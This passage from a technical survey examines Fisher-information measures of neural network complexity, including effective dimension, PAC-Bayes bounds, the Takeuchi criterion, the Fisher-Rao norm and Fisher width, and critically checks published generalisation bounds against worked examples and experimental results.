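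One test network has two hidden layers of rectified linear units, one output and 100 random training inputs. The formulas give α = 2, κ₁ = 1.575 and κ₂ = 0.401. At a width of 1,000, the network has about two million weights, a mean eigenvalue of 0.0016 and a largest eigenvalue of 826. Simulations of 100 random networks agreed closely with the formulas when the layers were wide.

### The tangent kernel

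The same eigenvalues appear in a much smaller matrix that compares inputs instead of weights. The tangent kernel K of a network with one output has an entry for each pair of inputs, equal to the inner product of the output's gradients at those inputs. If J stacks the gradients for all T inputs, then K = JJᵀ and the Fisher matrix is JᵀJ/T. Suppose v is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with a non-zero eigenvalue λ. Then

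JJᵀ(Jv) = J(JᵀJv) = λ Jv,

so Jv is an eigenvector of K with the same eigenvalue. The argument also works in the other direction, so the Fisher matrix and K/T have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Karakida and colleagues used the smaller matrix to compute the spectra in their simulations.

The large eigenvalue can also be derived from the kernel. In a wide random network, every diagonal entry of K is approximately ακ₁M and every other entry is approximately ακ₂M. A vector of equal numbers is an eigenvector of such a matrix, and its eigenvalue, divided by T, is the largest one in the formula above. The steepest direction therefore raises or lowers the output for all inputs together. The other T − 1 eigenvalues of K/T are all α(κ₁ − κ₂)M/T. In the example, the spectrum consists of one eigenvalue of 826, 99 eigenvalues of about 23.5, and about two million zeros.

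In 2018, Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that the kernel of a very wide network stays almost constant during training if the weights start at a suitable scale. Each component of the training error then shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, as in linear regression. The example network would learn the average of its targets about 35 times faster than the differences between them. Mao's doctoral thesis, *The Hidden Geometry of Learning* (2025), cites evidence that networks in this regime generalise worse than networks that change their internal features. The spectrum of a random network may therefore be a poor guide to the same network after training.

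The only change with softmax outputs is that the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ weights the gradients. With C classes, this matrix has rank at most C − 1, so the Fisher matrix computed on T examples has at most T(C − 1) non-zero eigenvalues. For 50,000 images in ten classes, the limit is 450,000, however many weights the network has.

### True and empirical Fisher matrices

Researchers often replace the true Fisher matrix with the empirical Fisher, which uses the observed labels. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Frederik Kunstner and colleagues warn that this substitution can lead to wrong conclusions about a network's curvature.

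For regression with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the empirical Fisher is the true Fisher with each example's contribution multiplied by its squared residual. If all residuals are 0.1, the empirical Fisher is 1% of the true one. If the network fits the training data exactly, the empirical Fisher is zero, whereas the true Fisher equals the Hessian of the loss (its matrix of second derivatives).

The two matrices agree at the best fit if the family contains the true distribution and the sample is large relative to the model's capacity. Large networks usually fail the second condition, and high accuracy does not guarantee the first. In Kunstner and colleagues' logistic regression examples, the matrices agreed for a correctly specified model with 73% accuracy and disagreed for misspecified models with at least 85%.

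Some authors, including Karakida and colleagues, call a matrix "empirical" when it uses the observed inputs but still averages over the model's own outputs. By the definition used here, this matrix is the true Fisher matrix for those inputs.

Sun (2025), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, looked for better approximations for classifiers, starting from the small matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted class probabilities. This matrix is bounded above by diag(p) and below by the rank-one matrix formed from its largest eigenvalue and the corresponding eigenvector. For the prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the upper bound is off by 0.96 in Euclidean norm and the lower bound by 0.01, while the matrix's largest eigenvalue is only 0.029. Multiplying by the Jacobians turns these into bounds on the full Fisher matrix, and the lower bound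 is again more accurate for confident predictions.

He also proposes a random estimate of the true Fisher matrix. For each input and each possible label, he multiplies the log-probability of the label by the square root of that probability and by a random sign. He then differentiates the sum of these terms once, holding the square roots constant. The square of each component of this gradient estimates the corresponding diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix. The estimate is unbiased because the signs are independent, so the products of different terms average to zero. Its standard deviation is at most √2 times the true value for one batch, and averaging over batches reduces it.

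The table gives the mean relative error of the diagonal entries, computed from 8,192 inputs per task. Both methods take about the same time.

| Task and network | Empirical Fisher | Random-sign estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment, DistilBERT | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| Topic classification, DistilBERT | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Inference between sentences, RoBERTa | 53.9 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 images, ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
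| CIFAR-100 images, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Spoken commands, Wav2Vec2 | 56.8 | 0.17 |

Entries with tiny true values can dominate a mean of relative errors, so the two largest figures may reflect weights that have little effect on the model's output. The method estimates only the diagonal, which is enough to estimate the trace but not the eigenvalues used in the dimension counts below.

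### MacKay's count

In 1992 the physicist David MacKay used the eigenvalues to count the parameters that the data determine. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix for the whole training set, which is n times the matrix for one observation. Let the prior be a Gaussian with variance 1/α in every direction, which has the same effect as weight decay. MacKay's count is

γ = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α).

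A direction adds almost 1 to the count when λᵢ is much larger than α, because the data determine its value, and almost nothing when λᵢ is much smaller than α, because the prior keeps it near its starting value.

Suppose a model has six parameters with eigenvalues λᵢ of 1,000, 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and α = 1. The terms λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) are 0.999, 0.990, 0.909, 0.5, 0.091 and 0.010, so the effective dimension γ, their sum, is 3.50. Increasing the prior precision α to 10 reduces γ to 2.50. If α stays at 1, collecting ten times as much data multiplies every λᵢ by ten and raises γ to 4.49.

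In linear regression with noise of variance 1, this count gives the expected generalisation gap exactly, provided the new labels are drawn at the training inputs. With weight decay, the fitted values are a fixed matrix times the vector of labels, and the expected gap per observation is the trace of that matrix divided by n, which is γ/n. Without weight decay (α = 0), this is AIC's d/n.

The restriction to the same inputs matters because a count of this kind measures how much noise a model fits, not how well it predicts on new inputs. In the earlier regression with noiseless labels and far more features than cases, new labels at the old inputs would be identical to the training labels, so the gap is zero, but the model predicts badly on new inputs.

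### Effective dimension from counting boxes

*A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension* (Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues, 2020) starts from Rissanen's formula. The formula's dimension and volume terms add up to the log of the Fisher volume after all lengths are stretched by √(n/2π). The paper combines the two terms into one dimension by counting the boxes of side 1 needed to cover the stretched manifold.

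Suppose the parameters fill a unit cube and the Fisher matrix is constant, with eigenvalues s₁², …, s_d² for one observation. The stretched manifold then has sides √(n/2π) sᵢ. A side much longer than 1 needs about that many boxes, and a side much shorter than 1 needs one. The product of the factors √(1 + n sᵢ²/2π) approximates the number of boxes in both cases. Dividing its logarithm by that of the stretching factor gives

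d_eff = 2 log( average over θ of √det( I + (n/2π) F̂(θ) ) ) / log(n/2π),

where I is the identity matrix and F̂ is the Fisher matrix rescaled so that its average trace is d. Only directions whose rescaled eigenvalue exceeds about 2π/n count fully. In simulations of small networks, d_eff was far below the number of weights. For a network with 55 weights it approached 55 only when n was very large.

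Because of the rescaling, d_eff can exceed the number of directions that affect the predictions, and adding weights that have no effect on them can increase it further. Suppose 100 directions have equal eigenvalues, all others have eigenvalue zero, and n/2π = 1,000. Then d_eff is 133 with 1,000 weights in total and 200 with 100,000. *The power of quantum neural networks* (2020) proves that the excess disappears as n grows and that d_eff tends to the largest rank of the Fisher matrix.

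### A generalisation bound and its tests

Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, restrict the average to a ball of radius ε around the trained weights and replace n/2π with κ = γn/(2π log n), where γ is now a constant of at most 1. They then prove a bound on the largest difference between test loss R and training loss Rₙ anywhere in the ball:

P( sup |R − Rₙ| ≥ 4Lε/√κ ) ≤ c_d (1 + εΛ)^d κ^(d_eff/2) exp( −16π L²ε² log n / (B²γ) ).

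Here B is the range of the loss, L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, Λ limits how fast the Fisher matrix changes, and c_d is a constant that depends on d. The proof covers the ball with small boxes, bounds the chance of a large difference in each box, and adds up these chances. The effective dimension appears in the bound because the number of boxes depends on it.

They evaluate the bound for a network with about 100,000 weights trained on MNIST, with ε = 1/√n, γ = 0.003 and L = B = 1. For n = 500,000 they report that the natural logarithm of the right-hand side is −98,507, which would make the bound almost certain to hold. The formula does not give this value. With these settings the exponential factor is only exp(−0.44), whereas d_eff = 23,474 makes κ^(d_eff/2) about exp(34,050). The right-hand side is far above 1, so the bound is vacuous. With the same d_eff, the two factors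 would cancel at a radius of about 0.4, but the guaranteed limit on the gap would then be 0.37 for a loss with a range of 1, before including the factor (1 + εΛ)^d.

The theorem also assumes that the centre of the ball does not depend on the training data, but the trained weights do. It requires a full-rank Fisher matrix, which a network with more than T(C − 1) weights cannot have on its training inputs, though Abbas and colleagues say this condition can be relaxed.

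They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As they increased the size of the network, both the generalisation gap and the effective dimension divided by d fell. When they kept the size fixed and replaced between 20% and 100% of the training labels with random ones, both quantities rose with the share of random labels. *The power of quantum neural networks* reports a similar rise with randomised data.

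The label experiment is more convincing than the size experiment, because d is fixed and only the data change. The plot for the size experiment shows d_eff as a fraction of the number of weights, whereas the bound contains d_eff itself. In the example with 100 active directions, the fraction falls from 13% to 0.2% while d_eff rises from 133 to 200, so a falling fraction does not show that larger networks use fewer parameters.

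*Fisher Width* (2026) proposes another measure of effective dimension, the trace of the Fisher matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue, and states a local generalisation bound in terms of it. In the random network of width M = 1,000, this ratio is 3,150/826 = 3.8. It stays the same at any large width because the trace and the largest eigenvalue both grow in proportion to M.

### Dimension that varies from point to point

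Ke Sun and Frank Nielsen, in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, define the local dimension of a network as the rank of its Fisher matrix at the current weights. This is the number of independent directions in weight space that change the predictions, and unlike the other counts it does not depend on how the weights are parametrised. On a training set of n inputs it is at most n(C − 1), the same limit the tangent kernel gives. It can vary across weight space, for example when a unit saturates and its incoming weights stop affecting the predictions.

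They use the local dimension in a description length for singular models. For a Gaussian prior with variance 1/α, and again with eigenvalues for the whole training set, their penalty is

½ Σᵢ log(1 + λᵢ/α),

where only non-zero eigenvalues contribute. A large eigenvalue adds about ½ log n plus a constant, as a parameter does in BIC, and an eigenvalue well below α adds almost nothing. Sun and Nielsen argue that this explains why large networks can have short descriptions. Rank alone would not be enough. At the limit of 450,000 non-zero eigenvalues for 50,000 images, a penalty of ½ log n each comes to 2.4 million nats, but listing the labels without any model takes only 115,000. The argument therefore depends on most of the non-zero eigenvalues being tiny.

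The derivation assumes that the network predicts every training label with near certainty. As the predictions approach certainty, diag(p) − ppᵀ tends to zero, so all the eigenvalues and the penalty do too. This happens for any network that fits its labels, including one that has memorised random labels.

Suppose a model with one weight w gives each of 100 labels the probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)), and w has a Gaussian prior with variance 1. The best fit is at infinite w, where the loss and the curvature are both zero. The formula therefore gives a total code length of zero, but the exact Bayesian code length is 9.8 nats. The formula assumes that the loss is as flat across the prior as it is at the best fit, but most of the prior probability is on values of w where the loss is large.

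The rank can also understate the complexity of a singular point. In the model y = abx + noise, the Fisher matrix at a = b = 0 has rank zero, but the learning coefficient there is ½.

The table compares the measures for the six-parameter model with the original eigenvalues at n = 1,000 and with n increased to 10,000. The prior has α = 1.

| Measure | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the Fisher matrix | 6 | 6 |
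| MacKay's count | 3.50 | 4.49 |
| Effective dimension of Berezniuk and colleagues | 2.80 | 3.15 |
| Trace divided by largest eigenvalue | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Penalty of Sun and Nielsen, in nats | 7.36 | 11.96 |

Two quantities that are both called "effective dimension" can therefore differ by more than a factor of two. Sun and Nielsen limit their claims to complexity and leave generalisation bounds to other work.

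### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") turns a description length into a guarantee about test error. The statistician chooses a distribution P over the weights before seeing the data and a distribution Q afterwards. The predictor draws its weights from Q. For a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds for every Q at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data:

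test loss ≤ training loss + √( (KL(Q ‖ P) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

The KL term is small if Q stays close to P or spreads over many settings of the weights. Let P be a Gaussian around the initial weights w₀ with variance 1/α. Let Q be a Gaussian around the trained weights ŵ with variance 1/(λᵢ + α) along the i-th eigenvector, so that Q is wide where the loss is flat. Then

KL(Q ‖ P) = ½ Σᵢ [ log(1 + λᵢ/α) − λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) ] + (α/2) |ŵ − w₀|².

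The first part is Sun and Nielsen's penalty minus half of MacKay's count. The last term charges for the distance that the weights travelled.

Two spectra with the same sum can give very different bounds. Consider a network with one million weights, 50,000 training examples, δ = 0.05, and a distance term of 1,000 nats. If every λᵢ/α is 10, the KL divergence is about 745,000 nats and the bound on the gap is 2.7, which is vacuous for a loss that cannot exceed 1. If the eigenvalues have the same sum but fall by a factor of ten every 100 directions, starting from λ₁/α = 228,000, the KL divergence is about 2,400 nats and the bound is 0.16. In this second case γ is 536, so drawing the weights from Q raises the training log loss by γ/(2n), or only 0.005 nats.

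Mao reports such spectra in trained networks, from work with Pratik Chaudhari's group that first appeared in 2022. The Fisher matrix and the Hessian have a few large eigenvalues followed by a long tail spread evenly over many powers of ten, like the input correlation matrices described earlier. The group used this structure to calculate non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds analytically, and Mao presents these bounds as evidence that the structure of the inputs helps networks to generalise.

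The inputs alone cannot explain generalisation, because shuffling the labels prevents it but leaves the input correlation matrix unchanged. A useful bound must therefore also depend on the labels, through the Hessian of the trained network or the distance from the initial weights.

Non-vacuous bounds can still be far from the measured error. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained some of the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks by searching numerically for a good Q. One of their networks, with 600 hidden units, separated the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The bound on its test error was about 16%, but the measured error was about 3%.

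### The Takeuchi criterion

Kei Takeuchi published a criterion in 1976 that estimates the gap itself, without assuming that the family contains the true distribution. Let H be the Hessian of the expected loss at the best member of the family, and let C now be the covariance matrix of the loss gradient for a single observation there. With n observations, the training loss has an average gradient g at this point, with mean zero and covariance C/n. The fitted parameters move by −H⁻¹g. This lowers the training loss by ½gᵀH⁻¹g and raises the test loss by the same amount, so the expected gap is

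Tr(H⁻¹C) / n,

where Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. If the family contains the truth, H and C both equal the Fisher matrix, the trace is d, and the formula gives AIC's gap of d/n. For the circle model with the truth off the circle, C = r² and H = rρ, which gives the gap of r/(ρn) derived earlier. With weight decay, H becomes H + α/n, and if C = H, the estimate is MacKay's γ/n.

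H measures curvature and C measures noise, and the two can differ widely even in a simple regression. If a model assumes noise of variance 1 but the true variance is 4, then C = 4H and the gap is 4d/n. The factor of 4 cannot be worked out from the parameter count or the curvature.

The distinction between H and C matches the one between the true and empirical Fisher matrices. For a classifier that fits well, the true Fisher approximates H. The empirical Fisher, which is the average outer product of the gradients, approximates C at the best member. Kunstner and colleagues similarly suggest that the empirical Fisher may help optimisation by adapting to gradient noise instead of curvature.

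Valentin Thomas and colleagues tested the criterion in 2020 on small fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. They shrank the images so they could compute the full matrices. The criterion closely followed the measured generalisation gap across architectures, training settings and sample sizes, but flatness measures that use only the Hessian did not. The ratio of the traces of C and the Fisher matrix also followed the gap well and takes much less computation.

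This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the criterion predicts the size of the gap in nats, with no adjustable constant. The tests of effective dimension show only that two curves rise and fall together, and a PAC-Bayes bound sets an upper limit that may be several times too high. MacKay's count also predicts the size of the gap, but under narrower assumptions about the noise and the inputs.

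The criterion is less useful as a substitute for test data. A network that fits its training set perfectly has almost no gradient on any training example, so C estimated from those examples is close to zero, as is the predicted gap. A reliable estimate of C requires examples that the network has not trained on, and one could use those examples to measure the gap directly. The derivation also assumes that the fitted weights are close to the best ones and that the loss is nearly quadratic between them. Large networks can violate these assumptions, and computing H⁻¹C exactly is impractical for them.

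## Capacity measures built on the Fisher metric

A capacity measure is a number, computed from a trained network and its training data, that should be larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap. Unlike the Takeuchi criterion, it does not have to give the size of the gap in nats, so it can take much less computation. It should also be the same for any two settings of the weights that give the same predictions. Fisher lengths do not change when the model is reparameterised, so they are a natural starting point. Researchers have used them to define the length of a network's weight vector and the width of a set of weight vectors.

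### The Fisher-Rao norm

Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2019), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, define the Fisher-Rao norm of a network with weights θ by

‖θ‖² = θᵀ G(θ) θ = E[ (θ · ∇ℓ)² ],

where ℓ is the log loss on one example and ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the weights. The formula treats the whole weight vector as a single step and measures its Fisher length with the metric at θ. They interpret the result as an approximate distance from the network whose weights are all zero. It is not a norm in the strict sense, because the triangle inequality can fail.

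The definition seems to require a gradient for every weight, but in networks of rectified linear units without biases a shortcut exists. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number c multiplies the output f by c. Differentiating f(cW) = c f(W) with respect to c, at c = 1, gives Euler's identity: the sum over that layer of each weight times the derivative of f with respect to it equals f. A network with L hidden layers has L + 1 layers of weights, so θ · ∇f = (L + 1) f. The chain rule then gives

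‖θ‖² = (L + 1)² E[ (Σₖ fₖ ∂ℓ/∂fₖ)² ],

where k runs over the outputs. One forward pass over the data is enough to compute it.

For a Gaussian output with variance 1, the norm is L + 1 times the root mean square of the output. For a softmax classifier, the expression in brackets is the average logit under the predicted probabilities minus the logit of the label. If the labels are drawn from these probabilities, the squared norm is (L + 1)² times the variance of the logits under them, averaged over inputs.

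In the model y = abx + noise from the section on singular models, with inputs of mean square 1, the norm is 2|ab|. The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) give the same predictions and both have norm 2. Liang and colleagues prove that any two networks of the same depth that compute the same function have the same norm. The norm does depend on depth, since the one-weight model y = wx with slope 1 has norm 1. Dividing the norm by L + 1 removes this difference and gives a quantity that depends only on the network's outputs.

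A nonlinear change of parameters can change the Fisher–Rao norm. A fair coin has norm 1 if the parameter is the probability of heads and norm 0 if it is the log-odds. The parameter is zero for a coin that always lands tails in the first case and for a fair coin in the second. Liang and colleagues note that the exact invariance holds for linear changes of parameters.

### Older norms and the missing bound

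Several earlier capacity measures multiply the sizes of the weight matrices. The spectral norm of a network, for example, is the product of the largest singular values of its layers. The path norm sums the products of absolute weights along every path from input to output. Liang and colleagues prove that the Fisher-Rao norm divided by L + 1 is at most the spectral norm, the path norm or either of two other matrix norms, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the inputs. Their proof is for a single output and the absolute loss |f − y|, for which the divided norm is again the root mean square output.

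The proof for the spectral norm works backwards from the output. Each weight matrix can lengthen the signal by a factor of at most its largest singular value, and a rectified linear unit cannot lengthen it. The output for an input x is therefore at most the length of x times the spectral norm. The inequality can be very loose. For example, if two hidden units both compute max(0, x) and the output is the first minus the second, the function is zero everywhere, so its Fisher-Rao norm is zero, but the spectral norm and the path norm are both 2.

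However, a lower bound on the other norms helps little in proving a generalisation bound. Existing theorems limit the generalisation gap for networks with a small spectral or path norm. These networks also have a small Fisher-Rao norm, but so do many networks that the theorems do not cover.

Liang and colleagues prove a complete bound only for deep linear networks with one output. It concerns the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match random signs. For each pattern of N random signs, take the largest average product of sign and output that any function in the set achieves on the N training inputs, then average over patterns. For deep linear networks whose Fisher-Rao norm is at most (L + 1)γ, this is at most

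γ √(p/N),

where p is the number of input features. A deep linear network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs, and the norm limits the size of that sum, so neither depth nor width appears. For the 3,072 input values and 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the bound is 0.25γ.

For rectified networks, their bound has an additional term, which is the largest distance from any function in the Fisher-Rao set to the nearest function with a small spectral norm. They do not limit the size of this term, which does not shrink with N and cannot do so for networks that can memorise. Suppose a network is wide enough to produce any outputs on the N training inputs, and the norm is an average over those inputs. For any pattern of signs, the set then contains a function whose outputs are γ times that pattern, so the set's Rademacher complexity is exactly γ for every N the network can memorise.

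The problem is more severe with softmax outputs. With two labels and one logit f, the variance of the logit is p(1 − p)f², which is zero at p = 0.5, peaks at 0.44 near p = 0.92 and falls to 0.05 at p = 0.999. With ten labels the maximum is about 2.06. The Fisher-Rao norm under the model's own labels therefore never exceeds 1.43(L + 1) in a ten-class network, even one that has memorised random labels, so an upper limit at this level excludes no such network.

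### Tests on CIFAR-10

Liang and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, without explicit regularisation or data augmentation. In networks with two hidden layers, the Fisher-Rao norm stayed about constant or fell as they widened the layers. In networks with 500 units per layer, it grew roughly in proportion to L + 1 as they added layers. They also replaced a share of the labels with random ones, in networks with 200 to 1,000 units per layer. A version of the norm that uses the observed labels, as the empirical Fisher does, tracked the generalisation gap as the width and the share of random labels varied.

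The table gives the values after training with an approximate natural gradient.

| Labels | Fisher-Rao, model's own labels | Fisher-Rao, observed labels | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.61 | 22.68 | 136.67 |
| Random | 2.12 | 35.98 | 205.56 |
| Ratio, random to correct | 1.32 | 1.59 | 1.50 |

The second column separates the two cases slightly better than the spectral norm does. But Liang and colleagues computed both versions of the Fisher-Rao norm on a test set, so the observed labels in the second column are test labels. The term in the formula is close to zero for a confident, correct prediction. For a confident error, it is close to the squared gap between the highest logit and the correct label's logit. The norm in the second column is therefore roughly (L + 1) times the typical size of that gap times the square root of the test error.

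A measure that contains the test error will track the generalisation gap. Mao and colleagues' fully connected networks had a median test error of 39.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90% for random labels. This increase in test error alone would multiply the norm by 1.51, close to the measured 1.59. The experiment therefore does not show that the norm can predict the gap from training data.

### A comparison of forty measures

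Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a stricter test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, in which no measure could use held-out data. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They stopped training when the log loss reached 0.01, so that differences in training loss could not predict the generalisation gap. They repeated the experiment five times and also ran it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, for a total of more than 10,000 networks.

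They scored about 40 measures by Kendall's rank correlation τ. For every pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the larger measure also had the larger generalisation gap. A τ of 1 means the two rankings agree on every pair, and 0 means they agree on half. They computed a second score, Ψ, by comparing only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter and averaging over the seven hyperparameters. This guards against measures that succeed through one hyperparameter alone. They calculated that a measure that ordered networks of different depths perfectly and all other pairs at random would have τ = 0.36 but Ψ = 0.11.

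The table compares the Fisher-Rao norm with some other capacity measures. The depth column gives the correlation among CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in depth. The last row gives the score for the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

| Measure | τ, CIFAR-10 | Ψ, CIFAR-10 | Depth only | τ, SVHN | Ψ, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
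| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Gradient variance at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Fisher-Rao norm | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.55 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Spectral norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.62 | −0.33 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

The Fisher-Rao norm ranks about 54% of the CIFAR-10 pairs and 36% of the SVHN pairs correctly, where chance gives 50%. The path norm ranks 69% and 78% correctly. A test of conditional mutual information gave a similar order. It scores each measure from 0 to 1 by how much information the measure gives about the generalisation gap once up to two hyperparameters are known. The Fisher-Rao norm scored 0.001, the path norm 0.024 and relative sharpness 0.054.

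Most of the failure comes from depth. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this experiment but larger Fisher-Rao norms. For the other six hyperparameters, the Fisher-Rao norm's average correlation on CIFAR-10 is 0.27, compared with 0.21 for the path norm. On SVHN the Fisher-Rao norm's is lower, at 0.13 compared with 0.18.

The depth result depends partly on the formula. Euler's identity gives two equivalent forms of the norm, one with gradients with respect to the weights and one with gradients with respect to the outputs and a factor of (L + 1)². The formula that Jiang and colleagues print combines the weight gradients with a squared depth factor, so it counts depth twice. Their appendix also lists two variants whose correlations for the other six hyperparameters match the original's to four decimal places, so they probably differ from it only in how they scale with depth. Averaged over the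 five runs, the variants improve the depth correlation from −0.53 to −0.09 and the overall τ from 0.10 to 0.22, which is still well below the path norm's 0.37.

These networks also used batch normalisation, which Jiang and colleagues merged into the weights before computing any measure. Merging adds bias terms, and Euler's identity is not exact for networks that have them.

### Averages and worst cases

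*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to averaging correlations at all. It argues that a theory of generalisation should give reasonable predictions in every setting it claims to cover, and that an average can hide a setting where the theory always fails. For example, the Fisher-Rao norm has a positive average Ψ of 0.15 on CIFAR-10, but its correlation for depth is −0.55.

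"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" (2020) tests 24 measures on thousands of new training runs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which vary in width, depth, learning rate and training set size. It checks whether each measure predicts the direction in which the generalisation gap changes between two runs, using more than 1.6 million pairs. Scored by its worst setting, no measure did better than a coin flip, and every measure was wrong every time for at least one change of settings. Most measures were reliable when only the training set size changed, and norm-based measures did best for changes of learning rate. No measure reliably predicted the effect of width or depth, although some based on PAC-Bayes bounds did so in many of the settings.

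They also give an example of a valid bound that explains little. A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary, and a standard bound on its error grows with the length of its weight vector. Doubling the weights after training doubles the bound but leaves every classification unchanged. The Fisher-Rao norm has the same weakness, since under the absolute loss, doubling all the weights of a network with L hidden layers multiplies the norm by 2^(L+1) without changing any predicted label.

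A later comparison on medical images gave partly similar results. In *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021), flatness measures based on PAC-Bayes bounds that account for weight size had the best overall correlation with generalisation. Measures based on flatness and paths were the most robust, and those based on the Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of squared weights, were the least robust. Many measures again failed completely for at least one pair of settings. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) still uses the rank correlations and the mutual-information test of Jiang and colleagues.

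### Fisher width

The Fisher-Rao norm assigns a length to one weight vector. Vu Khac Ky's *Fisher Width*, which also contains the ratio of trace to largest eigenvalue described in the previous section, measures a whole set T of parameter changes around a base point θ₀. It starts from the Gaussian width, a standard quantity in high-dimensional geometry. For a random Gaussian vector g, find the member v of T with the largest inner product g · v, and average that value over g. The Fisher width first stretches T by the square root of the Fisher matrix:

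w_G(T) = E[ max over v in T of g · G^(1/2) v ].

Directions that strongly affect the predictions contribute more to the width. If T is a ball of radius r, the width lies between 0.80 r√(Tr G) and r√(Tr G), where Tr G is the sum of the Fisher eigenvalues.

Fisher width is invariant under reparametrisation provided that the set T changes along with the coordinates. The paper's experiments instead take T to be the unit ball in the model's own coordinates, which breaks the invariance. In the model y = abx + noise, the width of the unit ball is 1.13 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and 1.64 at (2, ½), although both give the same predictions.

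The paper's main theorem applies to a bounded loss whose change between any two members of T is at most a constant Λ times their Fisher distance at θ₀. With high probability, the largest difference between test loss and training loss anywhere in T is then at most

C Λ w_G(T − T)/√n

plus a term for chance that does not depend on the width. Here C is an unspecified universal constant, and T − T is the set of differences between members of T. The proof adds random signs to the losses. The condition on Λ ensures that the resulting sums vary no faster than Fisher distance allows, and a general theorem then bounds their maximum by a Gaussian width.

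The paper argues that this bound replaces the number of parameters d with an effective dimension, but the bound still depends on d through Λ. For log loss, the gradient at θ₀ is minus the score s, so the condition requires sᵀG⁻¹s ≤ Λ² for every possible observation. The average of sᵀG⁻¹s over the model's own predictions is Tr(G⁻¹G) = d, so Λ must be at least √d. This derivation and the theorem both assume that G is invertible. The paper verifies the condition for logistic regression and for softmax regression without redundant weights, and leaves neural networks as an open problem.

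For exponential families with log loss, the paper proves a sharper result without Λ. The expected largest gap in a ball approaches w_G/√n as n grows. The largest gap here is the radius times the error in the average sufficient statistic. For a fair coin with log-odds varying by up to 1 in either direction, the formula gives 0.040 nats at n = 100, which agrees with the exact value.

This is the worst gap in a fixed set, and the fitted coin's expected gap is only about 0.010. A smaller set T gives a better estimate. Fitted parameters typically lie at a Fisher distance of about √(d/n) from the true ones, so T can be the set of all parameters within that distance. Stretching by G^(1/2) turns T into an ordinary ball of that radius, with a Gaussian width of about d/√n. Dividing by √n gives d/n, the gap used in AIC, whatever the Fisher eigenvalues are. The eigenvalues affect the width only if the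 set's shape depends on the coordinates, as with a ball in weight space.

### Fisher width on MNIST

*Fisher Width* reports results for three models trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, averaged over ten random seeds. The logistic and ridge regressions each had 784 weights and used only the digits 0 and 1. The softmax regression had 7,840 weights and used all ten digits. The table gives the width of the unit ball at different strengths of weight decay, with the ordinary Gaussian width for comparison.

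| Model | No weight decay | Weight decay 5 | Gaussian width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.028 | 8.25 | 27.99 |
| Softmax regression | 2.64 | 23.52 | 88.54 |
| Ridge regression | 24.21 | 24.21 | 27.99 |

Weight decay increased the width of the logistic model almost 300-fold, even though it normally restrains a model. Without weight decay, the logistic model classifies its training images with near certainty, so its Fisher matrix is almost zero. Strong weight decay keeps the probabilities closer to ½, where the Fisher information per image is largest. The ridge model's Fisher matrix does not depend on its weights, so its width is the same for heavily regularised and unregularised fits.

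Estimating the width is practical for models of this size. For logistic regression, the error relative to a reference estimate fell from 48% with 100 images to 2% with 10,000. Using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix changed the result by 0.6%. For a ball, the average squared length of the score gives the width to within a constant factor, and computing it would also be feasible for a large network.

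A further experiment compared the softmax model's generalisation gap with its width, for training sets of n = 200 to 20,000 images and four strengths of weight decay. At each strength, a straight line in 1/√n fitted the gap well, with R² between 0.935 and 0.987. These fits do not use the width, and many theories predict the same dependence on n. All 28 averaged gaps lay below 2.67 times the width divided by √n, but the constant 2.67 was chosen after seeing the data, and some such constant exists for any positive measure. The theorem requires a much larger constant, since Λ alone would be at least 84 for a softmax model with 7,056 non-redundant weights.

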